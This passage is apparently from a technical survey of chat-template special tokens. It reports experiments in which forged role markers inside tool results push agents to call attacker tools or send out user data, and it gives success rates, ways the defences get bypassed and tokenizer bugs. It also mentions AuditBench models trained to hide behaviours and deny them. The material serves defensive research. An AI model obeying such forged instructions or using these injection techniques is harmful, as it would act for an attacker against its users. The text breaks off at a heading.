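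The 400 models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, the option misses between 1 and 19 tool-protocol tokens that a message can introduce, with a median of 4. These 33 configurations are used by 255 of the 400 models (64%). In four models, the option also misses a role marker.

The table shows how many tokens the option misses in some well-known families.

| Models | Tool-protocol tokens missed | Other added tokens missed |
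|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 (seven models) | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) | 6 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss (20b and 120b) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |

The gap matters most for a format like Qwen's, where only the pair of tool-response tokens separates a tool result from the rest of the user's turn. Both are among the six tool-protocol tokens that the option misses. If the weather service's result contains the characters of the closing token, the tool response ends early, and a note about Fahrenheit after that point looks like part of the user's turn, even though the option meant to prevent this is on. The gpt-oss models also have a token that closes tool calls, but the option covers it.

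### Encoding message text with a second tokenizer

Zhan and colleagues propose a "source-aware encoder", which also covers the undeclared tokens. It uses the normal tokenizer for the template's text and an otherwise identical copy that does not search for added tokens for untrusted text, such as tool results.

This works because such a tokenizer searches for added tokens before it splits the remaining text into subwords. After the search, a normalizer puts characters into a standard form, and a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, roughly words, and represents them as bytes. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) then joins neighbouring bytes into subwords according to a learned list. BPE can only produce entries from the base vocabulary, and most models have their reserved ids outside it. In those models, no text can produce a reserved id without the search. A marker in a tool result becomes ordinary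 subwords, which decode to exactly the original characters.

Two easier ways to build such an encoder both fail without an error message. The first is to turn on split_special_tokens for the untrusted text, which leaves the undeclared tokens whole. The second is to call the BPE stage directly, which removes the search but also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer. The result loses leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. A programmer would probably test the code with a few markers, which come out correctly because they are plain ASCII. The damage would only show up later in real documents, perhaps as slightly worse answers about French text.

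Moonshot's Kimi-K2 needs a different encoder because five of its tool-protocol ids lie inside the base vocabulary, so BPE might produce them from ordinary text even without the search. For this case, Zhan and colleagues treat the text as a route from the first byte to the last, where each step is a vocabulary entry that matches the next bytes. They delete all steps that use a reserved id and take a shortest route through the rest. A route always exists because the vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes.

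On Kimi-K2, this method kept out all five ids and preserved the text exactly. But the shortest route may differ from the split BPE would have chosen, so the model could receive ordinary text split in unfamiliar ways. Zhan and colleagues checked how the normal encoder handles harmless text on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, but did not check how the special encoder handles it on Kimi-K2.

On those three models, the encoder changed no tokens in the harmless text tested, which consisted of 545 tool outputs from the banking, messaging and travel tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and 17 tool responses from another benchmark, InjecAgent. This is expected because the encoder only acts on text that contains the string of an added token.

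Zhan and colleagues also ran 57 AgentDojo tasks three times each without any attack. The agent scored 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The differences in the individual runs were +7.0, −3.5 and +8.8 points, none of them statistically significant. The test was too small to reliably detect differences below about 14 points. But the encoder hadn't changed any tokens in the tool outputs from these task groups, so the differences are probably noise.

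Encoding the parts separately can also change the tokens where they meet, because BPE can't join characters across the boundary. In 120 cases each for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this made the prompt at most one token longer when the text contained no marker. Spaces are the most likely cause of such differences. llama.cpp's documentation mentions templates that put a space before a message so that the tokenizer can combine the space with the first word. If the software encodes the space as part of the template, it becomes a separate token. Mistral's V2 and V3 tokenizers instead add a space each time they encode a piece of text, which the later Tekken version doesn't do.

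A bigger practical obstacle is that the encoder needs a record of which parts of the prompt are untrusted. An ordinary Jinja template loses this information when it writes the prompt as a string, and a program can't reliably recover it afterwards. llama.cpp's flags record it, at least for templates without the problems described above. If the server kept the flagged parts separate and passed the input parts to an encoder like this one, most existing templates could probably stay as they are.

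Splitting forged markers into subwords lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested. An attacker can still imitate markers with ordinary text.

### Deleting or rejecting marker strings

An application that can't change how the server encodes text can still remove role markers from the text beforehand. OpenClaw deletes the strings of common role and turn markers from web pages, emails and files before passing them to the model. According to its documentation, it does this because servers such as vLLM, SGLang, TGI and LM Studio sometimes treat these strings as real markers.

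OpenClaw's filter depends on a list of strings. The documentation names the markers of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss, but not DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. For incoming text it mentions only role and turn markers, so tool-response tokens may get through, as they do with split_special_tokens. A filter also has to recheck its output, because deleting one string can join the characters around it into another. The encoder needs no such list because it doesn't search for added tokens at all.

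Deletion also destroys information. Zhan and colleagues criticize the filter in StruQ, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, because it makes text with a marker indistinguishable from the same text without it.

This matters for documents that quote markers for good reasons, such as manuals, bug reports and chat templates. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a Qwen template. If the server encodes the markers in the file as real role markers, they create false turn boundaries in the conversation, even without an attack. If a filter deletes them, the assistant sees empty quotation marks where the markers should be and might save the file that way. The source-aware encoder lets the assistant read every character. Karpathy may have come across such a filter in 2024, when ChatGPT couldn't repeat the string of the end-of-text marker, but he couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had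 deleted the string or been confused by it.

Rejecting text that contains a forged marker at least makes the problem visible. Dimon Dev and Boldariev's template for gpt-oss checks messages in all roles for forged markers by default, though an application can turn the checks off. Rejection is reasonable where markers should never occur, such as in an appointment booking form. But when an agent browses the web, a single page that quotes a marker could stop the whole task, and the page's owner might include the marker for that purpose.

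Developers also tend to switch off such checks when they cause trouble. OpenAI's template for gpt-oss raises an error if message content contains certain channel markers. When llama.cpp loads the template, it replaces the check's condition with "false" so that the check never runs. A comment in the code calls this a temporary hack to stop the template from throwing an error.

OpenClaw recommends server settings that split or escape special tokens, and keeps its own filter for servers that lack those settings. Text that the model writes needs separate handling. *Little Bobby* (Carlini, 2023) describes how GPT-4 seemed to ignore the end-of-text marker when a user typed it, but switched to writing about obesity after producing the marker in a reply about a tokenizer. A coding assistant that reads a quoted marker correctly could still cut its own answer short when writing that marker to a file.

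## Measuring how much authority a special token carries

A model might obey a forged marker even when it is encoded as ordinary subwords, because its text is identical to a real marker's. If models usually did, encoding message text separately would give little protection. Zhan and colleagues therefore measured how much of a forged marker's influence comes from its reserved id and how much from its text.

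### Same text, different ids

Their main experiment uses cases from InjecAgent. In each case, a user gives an agent a task, and the agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. Zhan and colleagues drew 400 cases for each of the benchmark's two kinds of attack. The attacker tells the agent to use a harmful tool in "direct harm" cases and to send the attacker the user's data in "data stealing" cases. An attack counts as successful if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool.

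The attacker's instruction always sits in a forged system message, so a model that trusts the markers gives it the highest rank. Each case comes in four versions:

- reserved: the forged markers have their reserved ids, as they would on a server like vLLM
- split: the forged markers consist of ordinary subwords
- matched: the forged markers have their reserved ids, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are broken into smaller pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version
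- plain words: the injection has no markers, only role names written out as normal text

The reserved, split and matched versions decode to the same text, byte for byte.

The matched version is necessary because splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and a different tokenization can change a model's behaviour by itself. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split single tokens of ordinary sentences in two, at 526 positions, without changing the text. They then measured the probability that the base model OLMo-2-7B assigned to a given continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and the worst made it about 56 times less likely.

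With ASR for the attack success rate, Zhan and colleagues define the "identity gap" as

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split).

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases in the reserved version, 97.8% in the matched version and 39.7% in the split version. The extra tokens lowered the success rate by 0.4 points, and losing the reserved ids lowered it by about 58 points, or about 230 of the 400 cases.

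Any bias in this design probably makes the gap look too small. The split version uses the tokenizer's standard encoding of the marker's characters, but the matched version contains word fragments that the tokenizer would never produce. Any confusion from those fragments therefore lowers the matched score.

### Results for four model families

Zhan and colleagues ran the experiment on four open-weight model families with unrelated tokenizers and templates. The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

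| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
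| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

They repeated every run three to five times, because a server's results vary slightly even when the model always picks the most likely token. They accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run, and only the gap for data stealing on Qwen3-8B failed this test.

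On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the split encoding stopped between half and 84% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the forged template without its reserved ids succeeded less often than plain words did. A model may treat marker-like text with the wrong ids as suspicious, though nobody has tested this.

The extra tokens in the matched version start about 25 tokens before the first marker, so the damage could have come from disturbing the text right at the marker. Zhan and colleagues tested this by moving the extra tokens next to the marker. Putting them just before the marker changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. When they were just after the marker, the gap shrank noticeably only on Llama, where it stayed above 40 points. The gaps also appeared when they ran four of the models with Hugging Face's transformers library instead of vLLM.

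The choice of payload matters more. Most results rest on one forged block per family, and Zhan and colleagues tried two others only on Llama and Qwen3-8B. Llama's gap for direct harm hardly changed (54.6 and 61.5 points), but on Qwen3-8B it was absent with one block and 18.8 points with the other. On GLM-4.5, changing the forged role from system to user reduced the gap from 59 to 34 points, because the split user marker worked much better than the split system marker. The gap measured for any one model therefore depends partly on the attack used.

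### Why Qwen3-8B obeys markers without their ids

Qwen3-8B follows the forged system message in 75.3% of direct-harm cases even when its markers are ordinary subwords, against 20.4% for plain words. Most of the template's effect on this model comes from its text. Changing one letter of each marker to upper case lowered the success rate by 39 points on this model, but moved it by less than 5 points in either direction on the other three families.

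Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this turns out to help the attacker. Zhan and colleagues ran the same direct-harm cases with reasoning on and off:

| Reasoning | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 74.7 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 8.8 |
| Off | 35.7 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 49.8 |

The attack works with reserved ids whether or not the model reasons. Without them, the model seems to need reasoning to infer from the text that a new system message has begun. When it can't reason, it often calls no tool (64% of the split cases, up from 25%).

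The pattern was weaker on the larger Qwen3-32B, where the gap rose from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, turning off reasoning also reduced the split attack's success far more than the reserved attack's. The gap moved by only 2 to 4 points, because the split attack rarely worked on GLM even with reasoning on. An operator who turns off Qwen3-8B's reasoning to save time therefore has much more to gain from encoding tool results separately than one who leaves it on.

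### The authority of one learned vector

A model uses each token id to look up an input vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes with that vector. Researchers can therefore separate the id's position in the prompt from what the model has learned about the id. Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence of the reserved version and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers.

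On Llama, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the markers' own vectors. Replacing them with the average of the marker's subword vectors reduced success to 58.4%, but using the vector of a different reserved token, the one that marks calls to Llama's built-in tools, reduced it only to 96.1%. The attack therefore needs a suitable vector at that position, but not necessarily the marker's own. The vector of one ordinary token, similar to the marker's, also worked (98.4%), so this authority isn't limited to reserved tokens.

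The results for Qwen3-8B support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because splitting the markers lowered success by only about 5 points in this experiment, which left little for any replacement to restore. Success was 84.1% with the markers' own vectors, 76.9% with the average and 86.9% with the vector of the end-of-text token.

The token for built-in tool calls doesn't open messages, yet its vector works almost as well as a role marker's. This suggests that the vector carries fairly general information, perhaps that structure begins here, and that the model gets the rest from the role name and layout around it. But for Llama and Qwen3-8B, changing the role name from "system" to "user" moved the gap by at most 3 points.

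The "special" flag in the tokenizer configuration doesn't seem to affect a token's authority either, and it isn't part of the model's input. Zhan and colleagues built another forged block using only tool-protocol tokens that lack the flag, which the usual tokenizer option doesn't split. The gap was 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. With reserved ids, this attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than the forged system message, but its tokens clearly carry some authority of their own.

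### How instruction tuning adds authority

To find out when the markers acquire this authority, Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so counting their tool calls would not have been a fair comparison. The researchers instead supplied the start of a tool call and read the logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each next token. They subtracted the score of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool and compared this difference between the matched and split versions.

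| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A gap of +0.68 means the reserved ids roughly double the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's. None of the base models clearly favoured the reserved markers, and two favoured the subwords. Tuning shifted all three towards the reserved markers, while the effect of the extra tokens stayed about the same.

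The direction of the shift is more informative than its size. Seed-OSS has a smaller gap in this table than Qwen3-8B, although without the reserved ids the attacker lost 58.6 points on Seed-OSS and 8.1 on Qwen3-8B. One reason could be that the supplied start of the tool call was in Qwen's format for all three models.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the shift to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Reserved markers appear there only at real boundaries between messages, so their vectors can come to signal that a new message with instructions has begun. A forged marker with the same vector triggers the same response. Subwords don't provide this signal, so the model has to work out from the text whether a new message has begun.

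According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the vectors of the Laguna models' chat markers keep their random initial values until mid-training, the stage between the main pre-training and post-training. This made training unstable in the larger model, so its developers reset each new marker's vector to the average of its subword vectors before mid-training. Such an average did not work as a marker on Llama. If the same is true for Laguna, its markers get their authority from mid-training and later stages.

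But markers sometimes appear in ordinary text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that many models had apparently been trained on special tokens that should have been completely untrained. They suspect that the tokens came from code repositories and guides to language models that quote them, and that tokenizers converted the quoted strings into reserved ids. A few such documents probably don't outweigh all the genuine boundaries in post-training.

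The comparison of base and tuned models fits the account but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to train one model on data with markers only at genuine boundaries and another on data that also has them in the middle of messages.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. They took attacks on Qwen3-8B that worked with a forged template and failed without one, then split the role markers into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that such attacks depend on tag-like syntax, not on specific special tokens.

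Zhan and colleagues split the markers in the same way on their own cases and counted successful attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate for direct harm fell by 54 points, far more than when they split the markers into the tokenizer's usual subwords. Like Deng and colleagues, they then supplied the start of a tool call and measured the probability of the attacker's tool. That probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, almost exactly the earlier result. On Llama, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

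The measure was already at its ceiling on Qwen3-8B, where the probability exceeded 99% in every selected case. A drop from 99.998% to 99.860% is a small change in probability, but it cuts the odds from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1. The measure also begins when the model is already writing a tool call, so it misses cases in which the model would have made no call.

Zhan and colleagues also considered whether the selection of cases could explain the difference. Keeping only cases where the forged template worked and plain words failed raised the gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so selection doesn't make the effect disappear. Their explanation rests on their own forged block, since they did not rerun the original attack, which came from an automated search. But earlier data had already hinted at it. When Deng and colleagues split the markers, the model's average attention to the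 injected text dropped from 10.82 to 6.22.

A ceiling effect also explains much of the result in *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), which covers five open-weight models. The untrusted text is in the user message, and an attack succeeds if the model prints a certain string. When the system message only stated the task, the injected instruction succeeded in 62.4% of cases without markers, 92.8% with forged markers encoded as ordinary text, and 99.9% with markers encoded as reserved ids. The ids added only 7.1 points because the text alone had nearly reached the maximum. With a differently worded instruction, they added nothing on average.

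Results changed for some models when Yang and colleagues added a warning to the system message that the user message was data, not a source of instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction without markers now succeeded in only 4.1% of cases, but a forged turn with reserved ids still succeeded in 98.3%. Removing the ids lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, removing them lowered it from 99.0% to 23.3%. The warning hardly helped gpt-oss-20b with or without the ids, and it stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B. Reserved ids thus seem to matter most on models that otherwise follow the warning.

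Removing the ids can also make attacks more successful. With the plain system message, the average success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0% when their markers were ordinary text. Yang and colleagues point out that the injected instruction then remains in the live user turn. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, it remained in a tool result, which ranks below the user turn.

### Complete agent tasks and determined attackers

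InjecAgent tests only a model's next tool call, whereas AgentDojo runs an agent through a whole task and counts an attack only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Zhan and colleagues tested 409 AgentDojo pairs, each with one user task and one injected task, and found gaps of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B.

Attacks start from a lower success rate on AgentDojo, which limits how much splitting the markers can reduce it. Even so, in AgentDojo's travel tasks, splitting the markers reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 30.2% to 4.7%, a much larger effect than on InjecAgent. In the banking tasks, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.1% to 6.7%. The agent completed the user's own banking task about as often with split markers (24.0% of cases) as in the matched version (21.3%), so the attacks didn't fail merely because the agent had stopped working. Splitting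 the markers reduced attack success in all ten combinations of model and task area, and in six of them the reduction was significant in every run.

All these figures come from models that the researchers ran themselves. The experiment requires control over the token ids, which services that accept only text don't provide.

A determined attacker can regain most of the success that splitting the markers takes away. The best attacks that Zhan and colleagues found against split markers still succeeded in 81.2% of direct-harm cases on Qwen3-8B, 92.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 70.4% on GLM-4.5 and 72.6% on Seed-OSS-36B, which is 1.6 to 12.2 points below the best attacks without the defence. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues also found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that forged markers without reserved ids still work on current closed models. An operator can expect separate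 encoding to weaken attacks that copy a model's published template, but shouldn't rely on it against someone who can test attacks on the same model.

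## Keeping the format the same from training to serving

Even when every role has its own marker and no content can forge one, a deployed model can still receive messages in a format that wasn't in its training data. A developer fine-tunes the model with one library, somebody converts the files for another, and a server such as vLLM or Ollama runs the result. Each program uses its own code and settings to turn messages into token ids, and any of them can add, drop or change a marker.

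The published bugs usually add a token, omit the marker that ends a turn or fail to open the assistant's turn. The model then answers slightly or much worse, with no error message. Few of the bugs give a message the wrong role outright.

### A second BOS token

Llama 3's chat template writes a BOS token at the start of each conversation. By default, the tokenizer also puts a BOS token in front of any text it encodes. A program that renders the conversation as a string and then tokenizes the string therefore gets two. For a conversation that opens with a user message, the steps are:

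1. The template writes the BOS marker, the user header and the message as one string.
2. The tokenizer converts the start of this string to 128000 (BOS), 128006 (opens the header), 882 (the word "user"), 128007 (closes the header) and 271 (two line breaks).
3. The tokenizer adds its own BOS token, so the model receives 128000, 128000, 128006, 882, 128007, 271 and then the message.

These ids come from a printout in the Hugging Face thread *is added twice by the preprocessor*. The rendered string has only one BOS marker, so reading the prompt doesn't reveal the fault. Code in hpsun's thread, *two BOS token id is right?*, gets a single BOS token by having `apply_chat_template` tokenize the prompt as well as render it. A program that needs the rendered string can instead set `add_special_tokens` to false when it tokenizes.

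DeepSeek's format has the same problem. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr traced it to the same default and added that the fine-tuning trainer in TRL, a Hugging Face library, uses that setting too. Fine-tuning with TRL may therefore train a model on doubled BOS tokens without the user knowing. In *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, a talk about faults that Unsloth had repaired, Daniel Han (2024) reported that Llama 3 models lost accuracy when their training examples started with two BOS tokens but their prompts in use started with one. Mistral and Gemma models had the same fault.

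llama.cpp's developers have dealt with it several times. In May 2024, JohannesGaessler (2024) added a warning for prompts that start with two BOS tokens, because this is "almost always going to be user error". The warning leaves the extra token in place. In *about bos token*, somebody got it from a few lines of code that only loaded a Llama 3 model and called a ready-made chat function, and couldn't work out why. In January 2025, the developers repaired llama.cpp's *simple-chat* (2024), an example program that had put a BOS token before every message, not just the first. A later change, *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, repaired the code that removes duplicates. It had used settings from the calling program, and when these disagreed with the chat template's, it could leave both tokens in.

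vLLM had a similar report in March 2025. According to nike00811 (2025), in *llm.chat bos token duplicate*, its chat function rendered each conversation to a string and then tokenized it with a second BOS token. vLLM closed the proposed fix without merging it.

Measurements show that the extra token noticeably affects quality, at least for some models, although a reply in the thread with the printout says it doesn't seem to have much effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five inference engines, the programs that execute a trained model. They applied the chat template themselves to keep the prompts identical, but Ollama still added a BOS token, even with the setting that should make it pass a prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy, another engine, did so for one model.

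| Model and engine | Benchmark | Gain after removing the extra BOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | GSM8K (school maths) | 8.34 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama | GPQA (science) | 4.55 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on Ollama | GSM8K | 7.35 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on LMDeploy | GSM8K | 4.70 points |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.3% on GSM8K with Ollama and 84.2% with the reference software. An extra BOS token accounts for most of that gap. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no BOS token.

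Other differences in prompt handling can matter about as much. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models directly and through LangChain, a library that wraps the same engine and weights. With random sampling off, LangChain's prompt handling shifted Llama-3.2-1B's scores by an average of 0.049 on a 0-to-1 scale. The shift for Gemma-3-1B was only 0.002, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

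### What goes wrong during fine-tuning

Llama 3's base model has vocabulary entries for the chat markers, but Meta left them untrained, and some of their input vectors are all zeros. Anyone who fine-tunes the base model with the instruct model's template is using these untrained tokens. Han warned that training can then fail by producing invalid numbers.

Unsloth's repair sets every untrained vector to the average of the trained ones. This prevents the breakdown but gives all the repaired markers the same vector. If the input vectors are then frozen during fine-tuning, as many people do to save memory, the model can distinguish the marker that ends a turn from the one that opens a header only by the tokens around them. Han's other remedy avoids this by training the vectors along with the rest of the model. Starting from the instruct model is easier still, because it has already been trained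 on its own template.

Padding causes a different problem if it has the same id as EOS. Training software processes several examples at once, fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, and leaves those tokens out of the loss, the error that training reduces. With a shared id, it can leave out the real EOS token as well, and the model then gets no training in when to stop. The write-up of Han's talk gives an example with a content token, 42, followed by an EOS token with id 2 and two padding tokens. Only token 42 counts towards the loss if padding also has id 2, but the EOS token counts too if padding has id 0.

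Microsoft's Phi-3 had this fault, and Han described the symptom as output that never ends. Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini had the same fault. The usual repair is to pad with one of the vocabulary's spare tokens. Unsloth also removed an extra EOS token from Phi-4-mini's template.

A model that doesn't stop at the end of its turn may go on to write the user's next message, because in a chat the user's turn normally follows the assistant's. If the application stores the whole output as an assistant message, the history then contains a user request that no user made.

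Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found this kind of output in models they had built for *AuditBench* to test methods for finding hidden behaviours. They trained the models to show a behaviour, such as flattery, and then to deny it when asked. For some models, the second step used KTO, a training method that takes examples of good and bad replies. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts for side effects, they found invented user turns in 2,240, often reacting to the model's own last message. All but five of those transcripts came from KTO-trained models.

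The cause was that 11.2% of the training pairs, on average across the KTO datasets, had a user turn as the target instead of an assistant reply. These pairs were all among the good examples, so training rewarded the models for writing the user's part.

In the training described earlier, every text was in the role its author intended. Here the software trained the model to produce the wrong message. The text itself may have been ordinary, in which case a marker check would have found nothing wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for invented user turns fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

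### Faults in published and converted files

Developers publish a model's weights together with its tokenizer configuration and chat template. If those files are wrong, everyone who downloads the model gets the fault. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a good example. On 10 January 2025, Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) listed three faults in its format:

- The EOS setting pointed to the end-of-text token, although the marker that ends a turn should have had that job.
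- Padding used the same end-of-text token.
- The template always opened an assistant turn at the end, even when the calling program hadn't asked for one.

The wrong EOS setting put stray end markers into replies. Willison reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen them a few days earlier without knowing the cause. The third fault, a template that always opens an assistant turn, matters most for roles because during fine-tuning it would add an empty turn after every finished reply. Unsloth mentioned only that it might cause problems in serving, since most servers are designed to request the opening themselves.

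Microsoft adopted the fixes, but the new EOS setting left out a token that the model still used to end answers. In a later proposal on Phi-4's Hugging Face page, a user showed that the model ends many short answers with the end-of-text token. After "The capital of France is Paris.", it gave that token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. Since the configuration now listed only the end-of-turn marker as a stop signal, the model went on to write a user turn and continued until it reached the length limit. The software stripped the markers from the output, so only the word "user" was left of the new turn's header. The proposal would make both tokens stop signals again.

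Fixes also don't reach existing copies. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, someone pointed out that a modified version of Phi-4 still had the old files after Microsoft had replaced its own. The copy's maintainers fixed it but said they hadn't yet verified the fix.

Converting a model to another file format can lose the template altogether. Ollama, for instance, reads the template and the stop tokens from a separate file, the Modelfile. Han recommended generating this file automatically, because a template is easy to get wrong when rebuilt by hand. Unsloth's tool for custom templates requires an example with two exchanges, since one exchange doesn't show which line breaks belong between turns.

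llama.cpp uses ChatML for models without a template and, since ochafik's *tool-call* change, also when it runs into a parsing problem. A model trained on another format then gets the wrong markers.

### An unopened turn in a server

Correct files can still produce a wrong prompt if the server uses them incorrectly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case in unusual detail. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM 0.11.0, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

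Many requests that should have led to a tool call ended without one. The author suspected the prompt, so they rendered the conversations outside vLLM with the model's own template function and sent the finished strings to a lower-level part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared.

vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A program requests this marker with a parameter called add_generation_prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the parameters that the function explicitly declares, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for undeclared parameters. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text without starting a proper reply.

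A second fault affected the conversation history. When an assistant message contained a tool call and no text, vLLM changed the empty text into a list with one empty entry. Kimi's template printed this list literally, including the brackets. The message kept its role, but the assistant appeared to have written the list before calling the tool.

After Moonshot corrected the template files, the number of valid tool calls rose to roughly 1,000. Part of the remaining difference came from calls to tools not included in the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents these calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce.

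### Which faults affect roles

The table lists the main bugs and two others from Han's talk that are unrelated to prompts. The Gemma bug involved the activation function, a formula used throughout the network, and the Phi-3 bug involved how many tokens the model can attend to at once.

| Model and date | Fault | Symptom | Fix | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2024) | exact activation function where the weights need an approximate one | slightly wrong calculations | use the approximate one | output quality only |
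| Phi-3 (2024) | attention window of 2,047 tokens | none reported | set it to 2,048 | output quality only |
| Phi-3 (2024) | padding and EOS share an id | endless output | separate padding token | end of the assistant's turn |
| Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma (2024) | two BOS tokens in training, one in use | lower accuracy | remove the duplicate | output quality only |
| Llama 3 base (2024) | untrained chat markers | training breaks down | train the markers, or start from the instruct model | role marking |
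| Phi-4 (January 2025) | wrong EOS token | stray end markers | change the EOS token; a later proposal restores both stop tokens | end of the assistant's turn |
| Phi-4 (January 2025) | assistant turn always opened | possible trouble in serving | open it only on request | role marking |
| Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 | assistant turn never opened | few valid tool calls | declare the parameter | role marking |
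| Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 | empty text printed as a list | malformed history | handle lists in the template | output quality, mostly |
| AuditBench models (2026) | user turns as training targets | invented user turns | correct the data and retrain | whose part the model writes |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama (2026) | extra BOS token | GSM8K score 8.34 points lower | remove the token | output quality only |

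"Output quality only" means that every message still has its own role and boundaries, though the model may not respect those roles as well as before. An extra BOS token that lowers an arithmetic score by 8 points could plausibly also make a model worse at following its system message, but the benchmark scores can't show whether it does.

### How common such bugs are

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known count of bugs in this kind of software. The researchers collected closed bug reports for llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM up to 1 December 2024, drew a random sample from each project and removed reports that didn't describe bugs. Two of the researchers then sorted the remaining 929 reports by symptom and cause, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

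Only 41 cases, about 4% of the assigned causes, concerned input and output processing. Incorrect tokenization was the largest group among these, with 12 cases. One of them was a llama.cpp bug, unrelated to role markers, that split words such as "china" wrongly.

These figures probably understate how often formats differ between training and use. Liu and colleagues excluded reports caused by people misusing an engine, which could easily include tokenizing a finished prompt with a second BOS token. Wrong files from a model's developer, such as Phi-4's, are not engine bugs either. The taxonomy also has no category for chat templates. Many of the faults above arise when one program passes its output to another, so a count of bugs within single programs misses them.

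A newer survey by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, covers only silent errors, where a server returns worse output without warning. Of 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang, 25.5% belonged to a category that includes wrong chat templates and other model setup mistakes, but the survey gives no separate figure for templates. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) mentions another study, of Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, in which API misuse caused about 40% of bugs. A duplicate BOS token fits that description well, though the figure covers all kinds of misuse.

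### What a mismatch does to safety training

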